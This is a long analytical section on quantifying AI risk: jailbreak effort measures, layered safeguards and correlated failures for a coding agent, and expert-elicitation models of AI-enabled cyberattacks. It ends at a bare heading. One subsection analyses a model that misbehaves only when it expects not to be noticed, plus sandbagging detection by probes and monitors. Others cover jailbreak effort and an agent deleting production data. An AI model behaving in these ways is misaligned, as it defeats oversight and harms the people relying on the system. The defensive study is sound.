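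Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, had already defended attack probabilities, arguing that analysts can estimate them for current defenses and reassess them whenever the defenses change. They admit that absolute probabilities are very difficult to get from experts but think comparisons between attacks are easier. They also argue that describing threats in words is worse. For example, in 1951 American intelligence officials called a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", but the odds they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

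Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge only the attacker has. They also distrust high accuracy figures. A program for forecasting political crises could nearly reach its accuracy targets with a model that mostly repeated the recent past, but such a model misses the start of every new conflict.

Reassessing after each change seems reasonable when attacks are frequent, because new data soon correct a bad estimate. It offers little protection against a rare attack by someone who has studied the defenses.

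### Observed attacks and FAIR

Defenders of quantification can also point to records of actual attacks. An insurer that covers thousands of companies against cyberattacks needs to know roughly how many claims to expect over a year, not who will attack which company next. Last year's claims are a reasonable guide to that number if conditions are similar.

Littlewood and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this. If many attackers try one after another, each with little effort, a system's owner may see breaches at a roughly constant rate per unit of total effort, even though every attack is deliberate. A frequency based on recent cases could therefore be defensible for common, low-effort misuse of an AI system. It would no longer be defensible when a published method gave all the attackers the same advantage.

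*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk the way insurers do. FAIR divides risk into the frequency of threat events, the probability that one succeeds, and the size of the loss. Analysts give each factor a range of values instead of a single number. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the yearly loss.

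Suppose a company's middle estimates are 200 attempts a year, a 1 percent chance that each succeeds, and a loss of $50,000 per success, which multiply to $100,000 a year. If the number of attempts could be off by a factor of four in either direction, and the other two estimates by a factor of ten, the 90 percent range for the yearly loss runs from about $3,000 to $3.4 million (assuming bell curves on a logarithmic scale). The average is about $1 million, ten times the middle estimate, because a few very bad combinations account for most of it.

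This calculation treats the factors as independent, so Cox's complaint about correlations applies. Skilled attackers probably succeed more often and do more damage when they succeed. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of those two factors, the average loss rises to about $2.7 million. Analysts can include a correlation if they know about it, but Jackson and colleagues note that some FAIR-style models treat the factors as independent or only weakly correlated. They add that such cyber-risk methods assume human attackers with fairly stable abilities. The methods don't cover AI systems that attack on their own, or abilities that improve quickly.

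### Measuring effort instead of frequency

Even a weak system can go years without a breach if nobody attacks it. In *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, Littlewood and colleagues therefore propose measuring security by the effort an attacker needs to breach a system instead of the time between breaches. Their measure of effort would include the attacker's skill, experience and resources as well as working hours and computing time.

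Recent tests of AI safeguards report effort this way, usually as hours of expert work. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a flaw that was already public. They needed more than 7 hours and a new attack to defeat the other's. Since AISI eventually defeated every system, a yes-or-no result would not have shown this difference.

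The effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards also varies with the subject and the type of access. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of AISI's attack team, reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to defeat. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

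These are single measurements, and the time to a first success can vary widely by luck. If an expert's chance of success is the same in every hour, one result of 7 hours is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The measured times for two equally strong safeguards would differ by a factor of 42 or more about one time in 20. AISI also found that only one of the systems was broken through a public flaw, which is a further reason to think the difference is real.

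Measures of effort and measures of rate can be hard to compare. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 34 of them for a 95 percent chance of at least one success against Astra, and 6 against Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, and OpenAI also uses other safeguards. Nor can we tell from a refusal rate on a fixed set of attacks how long an expert would take to find a new one.

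Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, according to company figures cited by the blog XOOMAR. By the rule of three, this puts the rate below about 3 per 1,000 hours, if every hour is equally likely to produce one. At that rate, 10,000 hours of attacks a month on the released model could still produce about 30 successes. The hours may also not be equally productive, since 100 people working ten hours each could all try the same obvious ideas and never reach the ones that take weeks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after launch and that Anthropic disputed that it was a real jailbreak, so an assessor has to define what counts as a breach before estimating how often breaches happen.

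To convert the effort a breach requires into a frequency, an assessor needs to know how much effort attackers will spend. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a system. Of these, 900 give up within an hour, 90 keep going for ten hours and 10 for a hundred. If a breach takes ten minutes, nearly all of them succeed. If it takes seven hours, 100 do. That is 42 times as long, but the number of breaches falls only tenfold, because the more persistent attackers still succeed. If one of them publishes the method, the 900 who would have given up can use it within their hour.

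However, hours of expert work are an unstable measure of effort because computing time can replace some of them. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A measurement of effort should therefore include a date and a description of the attackers' tools.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that partly accounts for this. A method that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that requires months of specialist work gets zero. Another factor is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. That would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the same output would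 give an attacker nothing new.

### A model that expects not to be noticed

The attacker could also be the model itself. A model that misbehaves only when it expects nobody to notice resembles Brown and Cox's patient attacker, who waits until success is likely. The model's behavior the rest of the time reveals very little.

Suppose such a model carries out a million tasks and judges that it could misbehave undetected in 10,000 of them. It misbehaves in all 10,000 and is right about 99.9 percent of them, so the developer catches 10 cases. The developer reports a rate of 10 per million, when the true rate is 10,000 per million. If the next model misbehaves just as often but makes a tenth as many errors of judgment, the developer will catch only one case and may conclude that misbehavior has fallen by 90 percent.

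Correcting for the grader's sensitivity would not fix this. If the grader catches 90 percent of planted failures, the developer would raise its count from 10 cases to about 11. But the model has chosen the tasks on which the grader does worst, and there the grader catches only 0.1 percent of failures. Adding a second grader would fail for the same reason if the model can anticipate both. More data of the same kind would make the estimated rate more precise without correcting it.

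Littlewood and colleagues describe a version of this problem with deliberately planted software faults. Most of the effort goes into planting the fault, and triggering it later may take almost no effort, so they consider time in use a meaningless measure. They suggest instead estimating the probability that the system is free of such faults, which depends on how secure its development was. For an AI model, the corresponding evidence would come from its training, such as whether it was rewarded for cheating that the graders missed.

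A developer can also give the model good reason to believe that monitoring is off while a hidden monitor keeps recording. If the model misbehaves more often then, that would be strong evidence that it adjusts its behavior to monitoring. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the model might recognize the test. Testing whether the model can hide a forbidden action when told to could also help, because a model that can't is unlikely to have been hiding many.

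Another possibility is to look inside the model. AISI compared two ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Monitors read the model's outputs and written reasoning, while probes are classifiers trained to recognize signs of deception in its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors got worse as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task with tools, both became less accurate. One likely reason is that both, especially the monitors, sometimes confuse honest mistakes with deliberate ones.

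Evidence like this can change the probability that a model is selective. Suppose an assessor puts it at 5 percent, and a probe flags 80 percent of selective models and 10 percent of others. If the probe finds nothing, the probability falls to

0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 1.2 percent.

The 80 percent figure is hard to establish because researchers have to test probes on models they have deliberately made deceptive. AISI found sandbagging harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker models than in models told to underperform, so the figure depends on how the deception arose.

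The remaining 1.2 percent is the probability that the model has any tendency to misbehave selectively, not a failure rate of about one task in 80. If the model has that tendency, every copy shares it and may act on it whenever the monitoring looks weak.

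## Combining protection layers that can fail together

Developers rarely rely on a model's good behavior alone. They also limit what it can reach, check what it does and keep copies of anything it might destroy. Multiplying the failure probabilities of these safeguards gives a very small chance that all fail at once, but this calculation assumes the failures are independent, and there is good evidence that many are not.

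### A coding agent that might delete production data

Suppose a company gives a coding agent 100,000 tasks a year. In one task out of 10,000, the agent issues a command that would delete production data, the live records that customers depend on. That makes ten such commands a year. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

The company has five safeguards: the model's training, restricted permissions, an automated reviewer, human approval and backups. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst multiplies the safeguards' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs), but may count only safeguards that are effective, independent and auditable. Few of the five meet these criteria without conditions.

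The analyst assigns no PFD to training, because the agent issues a destructive command only when its training has failed. The figure of ten commands a year therefore already includes the effect of training. Better training would lower that figure, but also multiplying it by a PFD for training would count the effect twice.

Restricted permissions are the most conventional layer. The database rejects the deletion whatever the agent writes, so the layer fails mainly when someone has given the agent too much access. If that happens once every four years and a monthly audit catches it, the formula for failures that go unnoticed between tests gives an average probability of 0.25 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.01, that the layer will not work when needed.

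The automated reviewer is a second AI model that reads each command and can block it. Its PFD is the share of destructive commands it misses, say 0.1. This figure applies only if the reviewer acts before the command runs. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their monitoring of internal agents as offline, with reviews after a session ends. Such a monitor can detect a deletion but can't prevent it, so its PFD for this accident is 1.

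Human approval might also have a PFD of 0.1, provided that the person understands the command and has time to think about it.

Backups do nothing to prevent a deletion. They allow the company to recover, which turns a permanent loss into an outage. The analysis therefore needs two results. If backups fail one time in 100, these are

deletions: 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year

permanent losses: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year.

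A company that assumed backups prevent deletions would expect one deletion every 100,000 years when it should expect one every 1,000. Backups would offer no protection if the agent leaked the data instead of deleting it.

Both results assume that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful for human approval and for backups. The person approving a change usually receives the agent's explanation along with the code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer then tends to confirm what the agent says it intended. If the person also sees that the automated reviewer has passed the command, a strict analyst would count the two reviews as one layer. The mistake that gives the agent access to the data may also give it access to the backups.

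| Assumption | Deletions per year | Permanent losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| All layers are independent | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Automated and human review count as one layer | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Also, any access error that exposes the data exposes the backups | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The frequency of permanent loss rises a thousandfold, although no safeguard has become any less reliable by itself.

### When some failures share a cause

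Strict LOPA gives a layer either full credit or none. The beta-factor model, which comes from hardware reliability, allows something in between. Let β be the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause that disables both layers. If each layer has a PFD of p, then

probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Two independent layers, each with a PFD of 0.01, fail together with probability 0.0001. If a tenth of their failures share a cause (β = 0.1), the probability is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times as high. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause, so adding a third layer exposed to the same cause would lower the total only to 0.0010, while halving β would lower it to 0.0006. In the coding-agent example, a β of 0.1 between permissions and backups gives about 0.001 permanent losses a year, if the two reviews count as one layer.

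In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Even partial dependence removes most of the benefit. With a β of 0.1 across all ten, the probability is 0.01, the same as for two independent techniques.

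Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques require relatively few resources: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. One is that a model learns early in training to fake good behavior. Another, which threatens six of the seven techniques, is that good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

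Dung and Mai find less overlap between debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly. They base these judgments on argument rather than measurement and call their analysis exploratory. It identifies possible shared causes but can't supply a value for β. In the coding-agent example, most of these techniques would affect how often the agent issues a destructive command, so a developer that combined several of them still couldn't count them as an additional protection layer.

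### Hard cases

The beta-factor model doesn't explain why separately built safeguards should fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation for a related problem. To make software more reliable, several teams can write the same program independently and let the results go to a majority vote. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program written this way fails on input x. Two programs then both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

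probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of their average failure probability. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the probability exceeds that square by the variance in failure probability across inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. So even if the teams writing the programs never communicate, their programs will tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

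The same reasoning applies to protection layers. In every row of this table, each layer has a PFD of 0.01:

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a layer fails on a hard input | Two layers both fail | Five layers all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | 10% | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.0006 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the same 1 percent of inputs defeat every layer, five layers are no better than one. An assessor who measured each layer separately would find a PFD of 0.01 in all four cases, and so couldn't tell the cases apart.

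High reliability doesn't remove the problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹. When inputs vary in difficulty by a plausible amount, reaching that level takes 17 programs.

For the coding agent, a hard input might be a production database mislabeled as a test copy. The agent issues a command to delete it because of the label, and the automated reviewer and the human approve the command for the same reason. The reviewers also see a biased sample, because a destructive command reaches them only after the agent has misjudged the situation. If the reviewers tend to misjudge the same situations as the agent, they will miss a larger share of these commands than of a general collection of bad commands.

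Eckhardt and Lee's formula is for programs that come from the same population of programmers. For two layers of different kinds, with PFDs p₁ and p₂, it becomes

probability that both fail = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

The covariance between two layers' failures can be negative if each layer is strong where the other is weak. Suppose one layer fails on 2 percent of the inputs in one half and never in the other half, and a second layer does the reverse. Each has a PFD of 0.01, but they never fail together. This is a good reason to combine an AI reviewer with a permission check, which doesn't depend on how a database is labeled or how convincing an explanation sounds. A second AI reviewer is more likely to fail on the same cases as the first.

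### Experiments with redundant programs

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

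Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 tests and one from California failed 936. These two failed together on 325 tests, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

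About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson did not blame these shared faults on the specification, which they had refined after an earlier experiment.

Testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. An AI developer could have this problem if it tunes all its monitors on the same collection of bad transcripts.

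In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used agents and models from several companies to obtain 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Redundancy still helped. On average, single programs failed 387 times and majority votes among three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed less than once. About 68 percent of the possible trios never failed, and the others failed about 416 times on average, with a maximum of 419. Voting therefore seems to have corrected most of the errors made by only one program, but left a large group of shared errors. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle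 that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code from twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and below 30 percent when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so a developer probably gains little independence by using a copy of the agent with new instructions as a reviewer. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a safeguard is most likely to matter.

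### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Using a reviewer from another company helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

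Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. An automated reviewer may likewise approve mistakes it would have made in the agent's place. The 60 percent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not a β, which depends on how often both are wrong at once.

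Any one protection layer can stop an accident, so an accident happens only if all of them fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models were wrong on 1.6 percent of the questions, while the best single model was wrong on 9.5 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong together on only 0.003 percent of the questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

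Letting any reviewer block a command also means that more harmless commands are blocked. If each of 15 reviewers wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless commands, independently of the others, together they would block 14 percent, and staff would soon want to switch some reviewers off.

Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for effective sample size, three forecasts with an error correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts.

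None of these studies measured how often two reviewers miss the same destructive command. A developer could measure this by planting 1,000 such commands in realistic sessions, with no real data at risk, and showing each one separately to the automated reviewer and to a person. If each missed 100 and both missed the same 40, their joint PFD would be 0.04, four times the 0.01 obtained by multiplying their individual PFDs. The developer could use the joint figure in its calculation without estimating β.

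### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Some safety engineers, from a school known as systems safety, object that the whole approach focuses on failed parts, when many accidents happen because working parts interact badly. Carlucci and colleagues applied three of the school's methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, whose controls they reconstructed from public documents.

One problem they identify is that a shutdown order can come too late, even if a monitor correctly flags the agent and a manager correctly gives the order. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. An agent that takes 200 actions an hour would take another 100 in that time.

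Organizational gaps can also cause protection layers to fail together. In the published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found someone with authority to temporarily expand an agent's deployment before an audit, but no one with matching authority to reduce it. They also found no one responsible for keeping the permission rules up to date. They caution that companies may have assigned these duties without publishing them.

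Safeguards can also erode gradually. Staff grant exceptions to the permission rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision may be reasonable, but the same pressures weaken every layer at once. A new model can weaken safeguards suddenly if the monitors are still calibrated for the old one. If the agent writes much of the code, tests, and documentation, the company ends up judging the agent's work by standards the agent helped set.

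Carlucci and colleagues conclude that quantitative modeling does not work for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. There is no established way to divide such an event into steps, there are no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of models' tendencies are too immature to supply the inputs.

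LOPA can account for much of this. An analyst can count a late shutdown as a failed one, so that the PFD includes delay. Erosion raises the PFDs over time, and the increases multiply across layers. If deadline pressure doubles the PFDs of permissions, automated review, human approval and backups, permanent losses become 16 times as frequent.

Eckhardt and Lee's mathematics also applies when the probability of failure varies by week rather than by input. Suppose each layer fails 1 percent of the time in normal weeks and 10 percent of the time in the one week in ten when everyone is rushing. Each layer's average PFD is then 0.019. Multiplying the averages for two layers gives 0.00036, but the true joint probability is 0.0011, three times as high. For four layers, multiplying the averages gives a figure that is too low by a factor of nearly 80.

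LOPA can't handle an accident that has no clear beginning. A database deletion happens at a definite moment, so an analyst can ask what would have stopped it. But if a company's engineers slowly stop understanding their own code, there is no initiating event to count and no single demand on a safeguard. The objection therefore seems decisive for gradual loss of control and much weaker for the deletion of data. In their systems-safety analysis, Carlucci and colleagues did not observe a real company, have not confirmed that the problems they describe occur in practice, and deliberately don't rank them. Their work is most useful to an analyst as a list of shared causes to look for.

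### Safeguards that could earn a number today

Britain's Sizewell B reactor provides a precedent for giving software numerical credit as a safeguard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the reactor's software-based protection system originally had to have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻⁴. A later study showed that 10⁻³ would still keep the risk tolerable, and the regulator accepted that figure. That system had a narrow, well-defined job, whereas an AI reviewer has to interpret commands and explanations of every kind, so an assessor probably could not currently defend much more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

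For the coding agent, reasonable limits might be:

| Safeguard | Lowest PFD to assume | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | No PFD | The rate of destructive commands, from monitored use or realistic replays |
| Permissions enforced outside the model | 0.01 | Audit records showing how often access errors occur and how long they last |
| Automated review before a command runs | 0.1 | Results on planted commands, including situations that have misled the agent |
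| Monitoring after the session | 1 for preventing deletion | None would change this for a deletion that takes seconds |
| Human approval | 0.1, or no separate credit if it relies on the automated review | Planted commands during ordinary work, at the usual pace |
| Backups | 0.01 | Regular test restores, and proof that the agent's access doesn't extend to them |

By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a PFD is below 0.1 requires catching 30 independent planted commands without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.01 requires catching 300. Thirty variations on one mislabeled database would count as little more than one trial. The tests also have to cover the layers together, since perfect results from testing each layer separately don't show how often both would miss the same harder case. If the model might deliberately choose moments when review is weak, planted commands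 can't establish a PFD for either kind of review, because they don't reproduce that choice.

Permissions and backups are the easiest layers to credit because they are ordinary engineering. Their failures leave records, and a company can test these safeguards without knowing why the agent misbehaved. The company can also make them more independent, for example by storing backups under a separate account that no agent or agent operator can change.

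The company has to keep collecting evidence after release. Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety argument becomes a document that merely approves a decision. Carlucci and colleagues propose tracking how much activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and the number and age of permission exceptions. If the reviewers' workload doubles, the company should repeat the test of human approval. If it replaces the agent's model, it needs a new estimate of the rate of destructive commands and new tests of both kinds of review. Last month's test restore is still good evidence that the backups work, as long as the new agent can't reach them.

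## Filling gaps with expert judgment and scenario models

A company can plant destructive commands to measure how often its reviewers miss them, but no such test can show how many more criminals would try ransomware if they had a better AI model, or how much damage each attack would then do. Assessors who need those numbers ask experts, usually after splitting the question into smaller ones. A scenario model then combines the separate estimates for the steps of an imagined attack or accident.

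### SaferAI's six steps

The nonprofit SaferAI has developed a method of this kind and tried it on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues describe six steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories that SaferAI uses as examples allow 560 combinations, so the team keeps a few that are realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI.

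2. Split each scenario into factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

SaferAI also calculates an attack's chance of success as a product, by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumes that an attack works only if every step does. Experts estimate each step's probability as if the attacker has already completed the previous one.

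3. Set a baseline. The team estimates every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using crime statistics and past cases, and an outside specialist reviews the values. In one check, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The reviewer was evidently paying attention, though this doesn't show that the other nine were right.

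4. Choose test scores that indicate how much a model could help. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find.

5. Ask experts what each score implies. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step if it had full access to a model that could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth is within the range. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again on their own.

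6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random drawing that FAIR also uses. Each round draws all its values from the answers of one expert, picked at random, which keeps a pessimist's answers together.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
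| Attempts per attacker per year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 6% | 12% |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $24 million | $108 million |

No factor more than doubles, but the loss rises 4.5 times. Errors multiply in the same way, so if an expert overstated each of the four AI values by 50%, the result would be about five times too high.

The fifth step is the hardest to defend. SaferAI found no data linking test scores to the factors in its models, so it based the link entirely on judgment. Solving a competition puzzle is a different task from robbing a company, and neither test measures how well a model can deceive people.

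### Nine cyberattack models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It rates attackers from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable states) and estimates losses for three cases: no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and a future AI that solves every task in two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The best scores at the time were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench.

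| Attacker level | Attack | Estimated effect of late-2025 AI on yearly losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | Largest rise |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Rise |
| 2 | Stealing and selling access to networks | Rise |
| 3 | Overloading websites | Rise |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Rise |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Fall |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure | Rise |
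| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Rise |
| 5 | Espionage | Fall |

The estimated total risk was significantly higher again with the future AI. The ranges also widened in almost every scenario as the AI became more capable. No single factor caused the increases, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

Part of the reason for the two falls seems to lie in the statistics. The estimators did argue that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, and that lowers an average even if the best guess doesn't change. For quantities such as losses, SaferAI fits a distribution whose average is

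(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline loss per attack has a = $100,000, m = $200,000 and b = $3 million. Its average is $650,000. If an estimator then gives $150,000, $250,000 and $400,000 for attacks with AI, the average is about $258,000. The most likely loss has risen by a quarter, and the model reports a fall of 60 percent.

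All nine models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions push the estimates up. Their ranges describe uncertainty about average losses, not how bad a single year could be. An attack that happened once in a century and cost a thousand times the usual amount could matter a great deal to an insurer, but experts asked about averages may hardly consider it.

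Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and call the results illustrative.

### Who made the estimates

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine agreed. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of test difficulty, give a range and a written reason for most of the 50 estimates, and then revise them. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

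For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist looked through the answers for implausible values. The small-company scenario allows a comparison, because both groups estimated it:

| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of success | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% apart |
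| Quantities, such as the number of attackers | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk | Much smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |

Close agreement on probabilities therefore did little to reduce uncertainty in the final estimate. A probability can't exceed 1, but the number of attackers can, and the human experts also disagreed most about quantities like this. Mostly because of a few very high estimates, their combined estimate was so skewed that its average was above the middle half of the simulated values.

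The human answers also had faults. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group average, as someone aware of being an outlier might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their confidence much more sensibly than others. Because this check compares the experts only with each other, it can't reveal an error shared by all nine.

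The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions stated that it could solve all the easier ones too. They also disagreed with one another less than people did. One model played all five roles, so their opinions were not independent and their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

Asking an AI system to estimate the risks of AI raises a further problem. In the cyber study, the score that represented current ability on Cybench was Claude Sonnet 4.5's own, so the model was in part estimating the danger of giving itself to criminals. Jackson and colleagues, reporting in 2026 on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that such estimates are circular and that more capable models may bias them, perhaps strategically. Nothing in the cyber results suggests strategic bias, but the simulated experts estimated less risk than the human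 experts did, which is the direction a safety assessor should worry about. If nobody can establish which group is closer to the truth, it is sensible to report both sets of estimates.

### Shared causes and Bayesian networks

AI abilities tend to rise together. A model that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the AI turns out to be either strong, with a 90 percent chance of completing each step, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. An expert who thinks the two cases equally likely would put the chance for any one step at 60 percent. Multiplying gives

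0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.8 percent.

But the AI is either strong throughout or weak throughout, so the correct answer is

(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 = 29.6 percent,

nearly four times as high.

SaferAI's questions could in principle avoid this error, because experts are asked to assume that the previous step succeeded. Success on the first step makes it more likely that the AI is strong, so the estimate for the second step should rise from 60 to 75 percent, and the estimates for the next three to 84, 88 and 89 percent. But few people make such adjustments in their heads. Tying every step to the same test score reduces the problem, since the score already indicates how strong the AI is.

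A Bayesian network can represent the shared cause directly. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow for an influence. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. In the example, one node for the AI's strength would have arrows to all five steps. New evidence about any node can change the probabilities of the others.

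SaferAI also draws its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but simple ones. For example, they have no arrow from the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier crimes presumably attract more criminals. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks more ambitiously, with phishing as its case study. Its networks model the wider system of causes behind a threat instead of the steps of one attack, and they include separate nodes for defenders' measures.

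More detail requires more estimates. A node with two possible states and three causes, each also with two states, needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. Even listing which factors move together is a lot of work, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45. If experts can only guess at the links, adding them may introduce as much uncertainty as it removes. For a model like SaferAI's, it would probably be worth adding one shared node for the strength of the AI, but not most of the other links.

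### Bands instead of point estimates

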